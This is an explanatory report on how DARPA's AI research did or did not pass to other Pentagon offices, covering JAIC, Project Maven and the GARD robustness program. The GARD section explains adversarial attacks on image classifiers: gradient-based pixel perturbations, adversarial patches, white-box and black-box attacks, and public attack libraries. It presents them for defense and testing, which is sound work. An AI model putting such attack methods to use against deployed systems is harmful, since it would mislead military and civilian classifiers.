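# DARPA's place among the Pentagon's AI organizations

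## The organizations and how they divided AI work in 2019

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies, universities and government laboratories to do high-risk research for the US military. It has funded work on artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 1960s. DARPA does not supply the armed forces with finished equipment, and its programs end after a few years, so a result that works still needs another organization to develop it, buy it or put it to use. For most of DARPA's history that organization was usually one of the military services. Since 2015 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has added central offices that try to get AI into service.

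The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened in 2015 to find technology that companies already sell and adapt it to military problems. In June 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan told the Pentagon's chief information officer to set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to spread AI across all the services. In 2022 the Pentagon formed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) by merging JAIC with the office of the chief data officer, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists on short tours from industry), and Advana (a platform for pooling and analyzing the Pentagon's business data). The CDAO kept its name until the 2026 reorganization under one chief technology officer.

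| Organization | Founded | Task in AI | Time horizon | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 1958 | Research on new methods | Years to decades | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| DIU | 2015 | Prototypes from commercial technology | Up to 24 months | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (in 2019) |
| JAIC | 2018 | Fielding AI across the services, coordinating projects | Current needs | Chief information officer (in 2019) |
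| CDAO | 2022 | Data, analytics and AI for the whole Pentagon | Current needs | Deputy Secretary of Defense |

In 2019, DARPA and DIU reported to a different official than JAIC did. If the two sides disagreed about who should pay to move research into service, only the secretary or the deputy secretary had authority over both.

### Budget activities and transition

The Pentagon sorts its research and development money into numbered budget activities:

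- 6.1, basic research: the study of a phenomenon with no particular product in view.
- 6.2, applied research: work directed at a known military need.
- 6.3, advanced technology development: building components and demonstrating that they work.
- 6.4, advanced component development and prototypes: testing prototypes in realistic conditions.
- 6.5, system development and demonstration: engineering a system for production.
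- 6.6, management support: test ranges, staff and other overhead.
- 6.7, operational system development: upgrades of systems already in service.

Apart from 6.6, the list describes a path from the laboratory to the field. DARPA's research money is in 6.1 to 6.3. The Pentagon uses "transition" to mean passing a result to an organization that will develop, buy or use it. For DARPA, that usually means finding someone with money in a later category. The recipient has to want the result and must normally have asked for the funds well in advance. Many projects fail at this point. The Pentagon calls the gap the "valley of death", which *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) defines as the failure of promising research to become a specific product or capability.

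AI does not fit this path well. Some technical staff told Tarraf and colleagues that the Pentagon had designed the 6.1 to 6.7 system for large hardware projects, and that it was too slow and linear for AI. A model needs data from its users while developers are still building it, and once in service it may need retraining every few days or even hours. Tarraf and colleagues had themselves planned to assess the development and adoption of AI separately, but dropped the distinction because the two kept overlapping. Any division of labor in which one office hands a finished technology to the next will have this problem.

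### What each organization told the Senate

On March 12, 2019, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Joni Ernst questioned officials from DARPA, DIU and JAIC together. The official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), lists the witnesses as Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director; Michael Brown, DIU's director and a former technology executive; and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led JAIC for two months. Shanahan came from Project Maven, an AI program built on commercial technology, and used it as a model for the new center. Cronk's *DOD's Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Outlined Before Senate*, a Pentagon news story, wrongly attributes Highnam's testimony to Steven Walker, then DARPA's director.

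Highnam described DARPA's work as the most long-term. The agency's early AI programs ran on rules that people wrote by hand, as tax software still does. Machine learning, which finds patterns in large sets of data, had since become the dominant approach, and Highnam spent much of the testimony on its weaknesses. In one example, a little digital noise added to a picture of a panda caused a highly trained classifier to label the animal a gibbon with high certainty, though a person would have seen no change. DARPA wanted to make such systems robust and, beyond that, to build machines that could reason in context and explain their conclusions.

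DARPA did this through AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years that it had announced in September 2018. Highnam (2019) wrote in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, the written statement for the hearing, that the sum covered existing programs as well as new ones, so only part of the money was new. He counted more than 24 programs that were advancing AI itself and more than 55 that were applying it, for instance to find and patch software flaws. He told the senators that about a third of DARPA's programs either created AI technologies or used them aggressively. Together, those figures imply that DARPA had roughly 240 programs.

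DARPA could also award contracts quickly. It normally took six to nine months to turn a research proposal into a contract, but under a scheme called AI Exploration, it posted a topic and signed contracts within 90 days. Each contract was worth up to $1 million, and researchers then had 18 months to show whether an idea was feasible. By the time Highnam answered the senators' written questions, DARPA had made 48 such awards worth $45 million, and it renewed the scheme that August. DARPA differed from DIU in what it funded, since none of this research, Highnam said, was on systems anyone could yet deploy.

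DIU wanted products that already worked. Brown aimed to have a company under contract within 60 days and a prototype in the field within two years, or within 12 to 18 months for software. DIU published a sentence or a paragraph describing the problem and let companies propose solutions, whereas an ordinary Pentagon purchase begins with detailed requirements. It signed the resulting deals under "other transaction" authority, which exempts them from most federal purchasing rules. Since June 2016 DIU had given contracts to 103 companies, 43 of them new to defense work. Brown blamed the Pentagon's trouble with Silicon Valley mainly on "misaligned economics" and thought ethical differences were blamed too much.

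JAIC was to take AI that worked and spread it. Shanahan had 30 people on loan from the services and other parts of the Pentagon, and would have no permanent staff until the next fiscal year. The center would run a few large projects itself, starting with aircraft maintenance and disaster relief, and would help the services with smaller ones. To earn the services' cooperation, it planned to offer about $30 million for six to ten of these smaller projects in fiscal 2020, along with shared data, tools and computing services.

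JAIC's other job was to keep track of AI work elsewhere in the Pentagon. The order that created it required Pentagon organizations to coordinate with JAIC on any AI initiative above $15 million a year. Shanahan said in his written statement that JAIC would not control the projects or their funding, but would press for shared tools, proper testing and good data management. When Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether the coordination was happening, Shanahan said that it was "not fully in place yet".

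The $15 million threshold did not suit its purpose well. By one count, the Pentagon had 511 projects with AI as their main focus in fiscal 2018. Shanahan wanted central knowledge of even a $200,000 university project, since it might turn out to be just what the military needed for autonomous vehicles. The rule did not cover projects that small.

The budget request for fiscal 2020 gives a rough idea of how funding was divided. Of $927 million for major AI programs, DARPA was to get $409 million, JAIC $268 million and Project Maven $250 million. The breakdown omits DIU, and the Pentagon kept its total AI spending secret.

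### "6-4 and on"

Ernst asked how the three organizations coordinated their research. Highnam answered that DARPA looks for a user before it starts a program, and that he was "really happy" to have JAIC as a partner that would take on the work from "6-4 and on". DARPA would develop an AI technology through budget category 6.3, and JAIC would handle prototypes, engineering, deployment and maintenance. Software needs such work long after its initial development, and Highnam expected the new center to make transition more straightforward, if not simpler.

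This was still only a hope. Minutes later, Shanahan said that DARPA and JAIC were in early conversations about where the handover should take place, and added, "We don't have programs identified yet." That is unsurprising, since JAIC was nine months old. But the rest of the testimony gives reasons to doubt that much would ever have been handed over this way.

DARPA also had other customers. Highnam said it sought transition agreements with end users wherever they were, in the services or the intelligence agencies. It was also talking directly to the Pentagon's accounting and information-systems agencies about automating office work, and Shanahan was considering setting up a small team at JAIC in the same field. Much of DARPA's research was meant to reach the military through the commercial market. About half of its AI research money in fiscal 2018 went to industry, and Highnam wanted companies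 to build the results into products "that then the Department can buy back". DARPA's robot-car races had worked this way, contributing to a commercial self-driving industry.

Shanahan said that JAIC started every project with commercial technology, as Maven had done. The written statement mentions looking for field-ready technologies at DARPA, but a center under pressure to show early results had little reason to wait for research that still needed years of engineering. DIU was its natural supplier, and the two directors had already agreed that DIU would try out a commercial product and JAIC would scale it if the trial succeeded.

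### Predictive maintenance

Their leading example was software that predicts when an aircraft part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it before it grounds the plane. DIU found a supplier and began a six-month prototype on the E-3 Sentry, the Air Force's flying radar station. The team first ran the software on historical records and compared its predictions, part by part, with what had broken. Brown reported that the software could cut unscheduled maintenance by 28 percent across six subsystems on the E-3, and by more than 32 percent across ten subsystems on the C-5 transport. These were early estimates for selected subsystems, so they are weak evidence about the aircraft as a whole.

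The next step was a production contract with JAIC. Brown told the senators that DIU and JAIC were working on it and that any service would be able to order from it. JAIC had also started its own maintenance project on H-60 helicopters, which soon ran into the kind of data problems that Maven had faced. The maintenance records were often incomplete, wrong or too coarse to train a model on.

The software did reach the services, though apparently not as planned. According to DIU's *C3.ai, Inc. — Predictive Maintenance*, DIU passed the product to Air Force and Army customers in 2019 and worked with the Air Force in 2020 to add the HH-60 helicopter and the F-35 fighter. That account does not mention JAIC. The five-year, $95 million production deal that the supplier announced in January 2020 was also with DIU (C3 AI, 2020). JAIC may have helped in ways that were not made public, but the contract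 it was supposed to hold seems to have gone to DIU instead.

The product became established in the Air Force. The service's Rapid Sustainment Office built a maintenance system called PANDA, which runs on C3 AI's platform. Hardin reported in *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit earns Air Force System of Record designation* that the Air Force made PANDA its system of record, or authoritative system, for predictive maintenance in 2023. Two years later, the Air Force raised the contract's ceiling from $100 million to $450 million, through October 2029. C3 AI said that by 2025 PANDA was monitoring components on hundreds of aircraft, including the C-5.

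It is harder to say how much maintenance the software has saved. DIU reports a 40 percent reduction in unscheduled maintenance on the Air Force's high-priority subsystems and a 24 percent reduction in severe in-flight malfunctions for the Army, but does not explain how the services measured either. A Pentagon watchdog found that the military had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system, for reasons including poor data, workforce culture and limited funding, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog*. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) called for a way to report on such projects across the services. Congress's auditors at GAO noted in *Military Readiness* (December 2022) that the Pentagon had had a predictive maintenance policy since 2002, but that the services had made little progress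 until recently and had no firm plans for measuring results.

The case supports DIU's part of the 2019 plan fairly well, because DIU found a working commercial product, tested it and got it to users quickly. The case is much weaker evidence for JAIC's part, which was to spread such a product across the whole military.

### RAND's verdict on JAIC

Congress wanted a study of the Pentagon's position in AI, and in December 2018 Shanahan, JAIC's director, commissioned one from the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the military. For the study, Tarraf and colleagues conducted 59 interviews in the Pentagon, nine elsewhere in the federal government and 34 in industry and academia.

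Their main finding was that the Pentagon had given JAIC a very large task and few means of carrying it out. JAIC was supposed to synchronize AI work across the military, but the researchers wrote that it lacked "directive or budget authorities", so it could neither direct investments nor stop a project that conflicted with the strategy. It could catalogue AI projects, but they doubted how much that would help, and there was no agreement on what counted as an AI project. JAIC also had no five-year plan and no assured long-term funding, and people inside the Pentagon disagreed widely about its purpose. Some wanted a powerful agency, while others would have accepted a small center of expertise that set testing standards and handled programs from 6.4 onward, which is close to the role Highnam had described.

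Shanahan had been more optimistic at the hearing, telling senators that JAIC had the authorities it needed for the moment, but reserving the right to come back in a year and "make a different case". Within months, the study made that case and recommended a stronger JAIC. JAIC had paid for the study, which may be a reason to discount it a little, but Shanahan's own testimony supports its central point that JAIC did not control the services' projects or their money.

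Tarraf and colleagues offered two remedies. The Pentagon could give JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and staff, which would probably require Congress to act. Or it could leave that authority with the services, strengthen a central AI office in each one, and bring these offices together in a council under JAIC's director. The argument for the first option came largely from companies where central control had helped spread AI through a large organization. The researchers recognized a problem with this comparison, because the services are far more independent than the divisions of an ordinary company, and Congress had recently and deliberately given them more authority over purchasing. Some of the research staff they interviewed also warned that coordination would fail if leaders simply imposed it from above or centralized decisions about research.

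Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues also advised JAIC to begin with office and business systems and leave AI for weapons until later. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a short version of their study, estimates that large-scale use would take up to five years in business systems, five to ten years for most systems that support missions, and more than ten years for most AI in weapons.

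Congress soon made one change that RAND's interviewees had wanted. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 moved JAIC out from under the chief information officer and had it report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The 2022 merger came too soon afterward to show whether a stronger JAIC would have drawn more from DARPA. There is no clear public case of a DARPA program passing to JAIC between the 2019 hearing and the merger. That is weak evidence, since code and expertise can change hands without an announcement, but it fits RAND's 2019 finding that the Pentagon's research organizations kept in touch mostly through personal contacts and that the people who built AI had few dealings with those who would use it. The publicly documented handover came in March 2024, two years after JAIC was dissolved, when DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA's GARD research had been handed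 to the Chief Digital and AI Office.

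## Project Maven, an AI program built on commercial technology

Project Maven, Shanahan's model for JAIC, began 14 months before JAIC did. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work created it on April 26, 2017, with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wrote that the Pentagon had taken only "tentative steps" in AI and had to move much faster. He put the team under the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and told it to send him monthly updates. Shanahan directed the project, and Marine colonel Drew Cukor led the team.

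Project Maven's first task was to help analysts with video from drones used against the Islamic State (ISIS). Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, reported that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could study only a fraction of it. Nobody ever looked at most of the data. Much of the analysts' work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

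Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, put no lives at stake, and would not turn an occasional mistake into a disaster. Counting objects in video seemed to meet these criteria, but Allen pointed out that analysts can also use drone footage to judge whether someone is taking part in hostilities and is therefore a possible target.

The first algorithms used computer vision to pick out objects in the video and sort them into types, then alerted an analyst. Cukor told a conference in 2017 that the team was starting with 38 types of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

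### Label, train, field, retrain

The work began with people labeling more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets. The team wanted a million by the end of January 2018, because the algorithms had to work across different altitudes, camera angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. Training also took computing power that the Pentagon did not have in a usable form. It had spent billions of dollars moving to the cloud without planning for AI, Allen wrote, so the team built its own clusters of graphics processors.

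The team gave early versions to analysts while both jobs were still under way. The analysts, who knew the drones and the fight against ISIS, told the developers what was wrong, and the developers adjusted their work. Work had asked for 90-day sprints. By early December 2017, about seven months after the memo, analysts were using the first algorithms on real missions.

The first versions had obvious faults. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript of the 2019 hearing, Shanahan said that algorithms from a first sprint "are not game-changing". The team fielded them so that operators would say "They're not good enough" and explain what the next version needed. Almost two years into the project, he still called Maven's algorithms brittle, though he said the team had rigorously tested every one before release. Allen had called Maven "game-changing" within weeks of the first fielding,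 citing praise from users but no error rates. Shanahan's account is more credible because he had run the program and acknowledged its faults despite having every reason to promote it.

Maven's team defined, built and deployed its algorithms in parallel and kept the users involved throughout, Allen explained, whereas an ordinary defense program passes from one organization to the next. A DARPA program would have been hard to fit into Maven's cycle, because DARPA's programs end and Maven needed suppliers who would keep revising their algorithms.

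### Commercial suppliers

Maven's six founding members were not experts in AI or even computer science, so their first job was to find people who were. DIU helped them attract companies that had been wary of the Pentagon. Shanahan told the senators that "we went with commerciality every time", but acknowledged that some military problems would always need in-house development.

The team also bought quickly under the ordinary defense purchasing rules, which DIU used its special contracting authority to avoid. Shanahan credited a Marine colonel on the team who was both an intelligence officer and a certified purchasing specialist. This suggests the rules were a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who knew how to use them.

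Maven became best known for Google's involvement. Tom's Hardware describes Google as the original technology partner and says Palantir replaced it after it withdrew in 2018 following employee protests. Shanahan, however, told the senators in written answers that Google had been one of many subcontractors, had no direct contract with Maven, and finished the work it had agreed to do before withdrawing from consideration for a renewal. He still concluded from the episode that the Pentagon would have to adapt to AI companies, because most did not depend on military business and their employees might have ethical concerns about it.

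### From the intelligence office to the CDAO

Allen put Maven's initial cost at about $70 million. By fiscal 2020 the Pentagon was requesting more than three times as much, and the team had moved on to high-altitude still images and captured enemy documents and materials. In his written statement, Shanahan counted Maven's work among JAIC's early missions, but the intelligence office kept running the program until after JAIC closed.

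In 2022 the Pentagon began to divide Maven, with most of it to go to the CDAO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. But Congress had not passed a full budget for fiscal 2023, and its stopgap law held spending level and provided no money for the transfer. Margaret Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy chief, said this was the only thing holding up the transition (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Maven already had users, money and strong support from the Pentagon's leaders. A research project with none of these would have been in a much weaker position.

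After the split, the name "Maven" covered two related things, NGA's part of the program and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform. NGA's part became a program of record in 2023, according to a Palantir press release that DefenseScoop quoted in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The Army had tried out the Maven Smart System in an exercise as early as 2020. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract for the system worth up to $480 million, initially to serve five combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport). A year later it raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

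The Maven Smart System does much more than the 2017 algorithms. It puts data from many military and intelligence sources on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration by Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO. A user clicks on an object to register it as a detection and sends it into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, including which aircraft or weapon to use, and the user chooses one and acts on it. Stanley said this replaced eight or nine separate systems.

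### What program-of-record status changes

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. The new status would give the system its first separate line in the defense budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Feinberg also transferred operation of the system from NGA to the CDAO, put all its contracts under an existing Army agreement, and made the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for authorizing its use on military networks.

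Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that money was not the main reason for the change. In her view, the services do not organize training and maintenance for a system until they see it is a program of record, and Maven users had gone without formal training. But she also thought Maven had grown so fast because it had "very little structure", and that it would not have done so if it had been a program of record from the start. The new status might therefore slow the changes that made the software popular.

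Feinberg wanted to put Maven at the center of the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services, and was considering a new program office for that plan as Maven's permanent home. A former senior defense official raised another concern, saying that if Palantir's product became the platform on which everything else ran, the Pentagon would be locked in "for a decade". Maven had originally shopped among many suppliers.

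The Pentagon may not have met the September deadline. Eight weeks after it passed, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still described a directive to turn the platform into a program of record and did not report that the change was complete.

### The strikes on Iran

The US military used the Maven Smart System heavily in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign of strikes on Iran. Stanley said at a conference in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said at the same conference that the system had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September.

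The growth in users is good evidence that the military wants the software. The target figure is harder to interpret. It comes from Stanley, who runs the office responsible for Maven, and he was also the source for the same number in GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*. He did not say how many of the targets Maven had found, how many it had only helped to schedule, or how often it was wrong, so the figure measures the campaign's size but is a poor measure of what the AI added. The former senior official complained to DefenseScoop that Stanley's demonstration had given people the false impression that AI was running the war.

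Stanley said the Pentagon was good at tactical uses of AI but had not connected its supply and purchasing data well enough to plan for a war lasting many months.

### Who runs the Maven Smart System

In his memo, Feinberg had promised "clear lines of accountability" for the system. In the summer, the Pentagon appointed Army colonel Molly Solsbury as the system's program director in the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). By November, the Pentagon would not say who held the job. An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury had left it and that several other senior posts in the CDAO, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), were empty. Pentagon spokespersons did not confirm or deny this.

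The office's website now names only Stanley and his deputy. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who runs an AI company, told Vincent that reorganizations are normal, "but who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Someone may well be in charge without the Pentagon saying so, but an outsider could not have found out who answers for a mistake by the software.

### DARPA's contribution

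There is no documented case of DARPA handing a technology directly to Maven. Work did not name DARPA in the founding memo, although he sent copies to the directors of all the defense agencies, presumably including DARPA's. He gave places on the steering group to the intelligence office, the Joint Staff, the services and the Pentagon's lawyers, and let the intelligence office approve others. Allen credited DIU, industry and academia with helping the team, but did not mention DARPA. At the 2019 hearing, Highnam described DARPA's AI work at length, including research on automatic target recognition, but did not claim that DARPA had any part in Maven.

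Much of Maven is secret, and a contractor could have brought software from a DARPA project into it without any announcement. But a planned handover from DARPA is unlikely, since Maven fielded its first algorithms in about the time DARPA usually took to sign a research contract.

Some people moved between Maven and DARPA. The clearest case is Stephen Winchell, who was Maven's chief engineer, then led work on AI and autonomy at the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, and became DARPA's director on May 20, 2025 (DARPA, 2025). Shanahan went from Maven to lead JAIC, and Stanley led Maven in the intelligence office before taking over the CDAO. Winchell may have brought experience of fielding AI to DARPA, but his move is not evidence that DARPA's research had gone into Maven.

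DARPA more plausibly contributed indirectly. In 2017 Cukor called commercial computer vision "stunning" and credited researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, along with $36 billion that industry had invested the year before. Highnam told the senators that DARPA had funded computer vision research since the early 1980s, and about a third of its AI research money in fiscal 2018 went to universities. Some of that research probably contributed to the products Maven bought. But nobody has traced a particular Maven algorithm to a DARPA grant, and DARPA was only one funder of a field in which companies were by then spending far more.

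DARPA was also researching defenses against attacks on AI, which Maven's success had made more urgent. Allen warned in 2017 that an enemy could fool computer vision with doctored images, like Highnam's panda, or corrupt the data used to train it. Highnam listed both dangers among DARPA's research subjects in 2019, and DARPA later passed research of this kind, from the GARD program, to the CDAO.

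## GARD, DARPA research handed to the Chief Digital and AI Office

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019 to protect machine learning from people who try to fool it. A month later, Highnam showed the Senate Armed Services Committee two examples. The first was the panda, and the second was a stop sign with a small sticker on it, which a highly trained system classified as a speed limit sign. DARPA (2019) had introduced GARD with a version of the second example in which the software misread the sign as a 45 mph limit, so a self-driving car would have accelerated through the stop. Highnam told the senators that such attacks took "camouflage and deception to a whole new level".

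The two attacks need different kinds of access. An attacker who adds noise to the panda has to change the digital image before the classifier processes it, while altering the stop sign takes only a printer and a few minutes at the roadside. The military equivalent would be a sticker that makes software miss a tank or label it a school bus.

### How the attacks work

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the model) to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. An attacker usually leaves the parameters alone and changes the input so that the loss goes up. If *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the parameters and *L* the loss, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that achieves

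max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The limit *ε* keeps the change small. In a common version, no pixel may become brighter or darker by more than *ε*, so the picture looks the same to a person.

Projected gradient descent is a standard way to find such a change. The attacker calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss, then shifts every pixel in the direction that raises it. The attacker cuts back any change that exceeds the limit and repeats the process. Each shift is tiny, but an image has thousands of pixels, and the shifts all push the classifier toward the same mistake.

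This calculation requires the model's parameters, so researchers call the attack "white-box". In a "black-box" attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and must either send inputs to the model and watch the answers, or prepare the attack on a similar model and hope it carries over. An attacker using a sticker, or adversarial patch, can instead change the pixels by any amount, but only within a small area, and the patch has to work from many angles and in different light.

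The most direct defense is to train the model on such attacks:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* ]

In adversarial training, the developer alters each training image in the way that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the altered image correctly. This is slow because every training step includes an attack, and it often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. It also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a model trained to resist faint noise may still misclassify an image containing an adversarial patch.

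DARPA's program page, *GARD*, describes a field that had dozens of attacks and defenses but no comprehensive theory of why models were vulnerable, and where most defenses worked only against particular attacks. DARPA wanted GARD to produce defenses that would hold against broad categories of attack, and a realistic way of testing them.

### A test bed and a library of attacks

GARD's testing tools are its best documented product. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, later called the program's defenses "state-of-the-art" but gave no figures for how much they reduced errors. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging the defenses, especially since researchers in this field had often believed a defense would work widely and then seen it fail against a slightly different attack.

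DARPA (2021) released the tools to the public that December. The main one was Armory, a test bed from the contractor Two Six Technologies. *Armory*, Two Six Technologies' guide to the current version, describes a test in three stages. The software runs the model on normal data, then on data that an attack has altered, and then on the altered data with a defense in place. One simple defense compresses each image as a JPEG, which removes some of the fine noise that an attack depends on. Armory calculates accuracy and other scores at each stage, so a tester can see how much damage the attack did and how much the defense repaired.

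Armory takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library from IBM. ART began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code, and DARPA paid to develop it further. The release also included APRICOT, a dataset for testing how well printed patches fool object-detection software, and a collection of defenses from Google Research that were already known to be broken. Researchers could practice on these defenses to learn how to find faults in their own work.

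An open library of attacks can also help attackers. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, defended the release by comparing it to cryptography, which he said had improved because anyone could try to break it. The release also had a military reason. The Pentagon buys much of its AI from companies, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* points out that commercial AI needs defending too if the military is to trust it. Public tools could let a supplier test its product before the Pentagon saw it.

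### The announcement of March 2024

Turek announced the handover on March 27, 2024, in a conversation with Gregory Allen, who had worked at JAIC. He said that DARPA had provided "some of those tools and capabilities" to the CDAO and that the office could adapt them to military needs, according to CSIS's transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). GARD was about to end. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to budget documents cited in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

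Turek called the CDAO "a natural transition partner" because it served the whole Pentagon. If DARPA gave a tool to one service, the others might never hear of it, but the CDAO could offer it to everyone as a shared resource.

Before GARD, DARPA had already passed work to JAIC, then the Pentagon's central AI office. Turek and Allen both said that JAIC had received algorithms from Media Forensics, a DARPA program for detecting manipulated images and video. This was the kind of handover Highnam had hoped for in 2019, though a modest one, since Turek said JAIC took the algorithms to assess them and demonstrate them across the force.

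Turek also described open-source release and commercial sale as transition routes in their own right. Selling through a company was sometimes the most efficient way to spread a technology through the Pentagon, because the company had its own reasons to maintain the product and the military did not have to fund upkeep separately. DIU could then bring the best commercial version back into the military.

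In GARD's case the two routes overlapped. Armory and ART had been public for more than two years, and the CDAO could have downloaded them without DARPA's help. But someone still had to pay for adapting and maintaining the tools once GARD's funding ran out.

### JATIC, the CDAO's testing software

The CDAO did pay for that. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) shows that the CDAO was already planning a common set of software for testing AI models in August 2022. This became the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). By early 2024, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) listed 11 tools in the set, with ART and Armory at the top. The CDAO wanted JATIC to turn existing research on AI testing into tools mature and simple enough for the Pentagon's own testers, many of whom knew little about AI. JATIC's first tools were for testing software that classifies images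 or detects objects in them, as were most of GARD's public tools.

The work on Armory had begun well before Turek's announcement. Two Six Technologies told JATIC's managers in a memo, *Armory open-source strategy*, that it had started the CDAO's version in 2023 as a direct copy of GARD's and had since changed it radically. The new version was to replace the old one as the public release by the end of that year. Two Six archived the GARD version in 2024, and its guide to the new one credits both a DARPA contract and an Army contract for JATIC.

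This is close to the best case for a transition. The CDAO began paying before DARPA stopped, and the engineers who had written the software kept developing it, so nobody had to learn an unfamiliar system from its documentation. The overlap also suited AI development better than a single handover at the end of the program would have. But it was possible partly because a small team can maintain Armory, whereas a new sensor or aircraft would have needed far more money.

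The CDAO's version of Armory is narrower in that it specializes in attacks on the input of a finished model. Two Six has left data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, for future releases.

IBM similarly adapted ART for military testers. IBM Research's *Introduction to HEART* describes a selection of ART's methods with guides, quality checks and an interface for people who write little code. Another contractor built an application that joins the JATIC tools together. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation* lists JATIC's funding as running from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2029, so GARD's tools are part of a funded program for several years after the research ended.

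It is much less clear how many people use them. The CDAO's *Analytic Tools* still listed JATIC among the office's products in mid-2026. The page reported more than 17,000 users for GAMECHANGER, which searches policy documents, but gave no number for JATIC and named no weapon or program that had used it. Some of that work may be secret, but the public evidence shows that the CDAO adopted GARD's software, not that the software has made any fielded system harder to fool.

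### The same path for explainable AI

DARPA's Explainable AI program produced another of the JATIC tools. The software company Kitware joined that program in 2017 and built the first version of its Explainable AI Toolkit in a one-year follow-on project, according to its announcement of a $1.7 million Pentagon contract for testing software. The toolkit makes saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that an algorithm paid attention to, as Hu, Tunison and colleagues describe them in *Xaitk-Saliency*. If a model identifies a tank from the trees behind it, a saliency map may reveal the mistake before the model goes into service.

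Kitware was already discussing the toolkit with JAIC as a possible part of its testing process. The CDAO later included it in JATIC, and Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) reports another $2.2 million for a year of work on this toolkit and one other. Kitware still described wider adoption across the Pentagon as a goal.

Explainable AI and GARD reached the CDAO in similar ways. In each case, a contractor published its software, maintained it after the DARPA program ended and found a new customer in the CDAO. DARPA's choice of contractor may therefore have mattered as much to the transition as any agreement with the CDAO. A university group would have found it harder to maintain the software once its students had graduated.

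### Who was left to use the tools

The CDAO lost many senior and technical people in 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* describes an "exodus" but gives no head count. The office also closed its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. A CDAO official said the closure had "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had its own technical staff. The official would not say where the closed directorate's people, duties and money had gone.

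GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, covers a different part of the CDAO's work: responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for making AI safe and trustworthy enough to adopt quickly. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was meant to build that trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That month the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI. The division did not have to check them all, because the services and agencies do most of the responsible-AI work on their own systems, but three people were few even for giving advice.

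GAO recommended that the CDAO deal with the shortage. GAO also still listed as open an earlier recommendation that the Pentagon make someone at the CDAO responsible for working out who belongs to its AI workforce.

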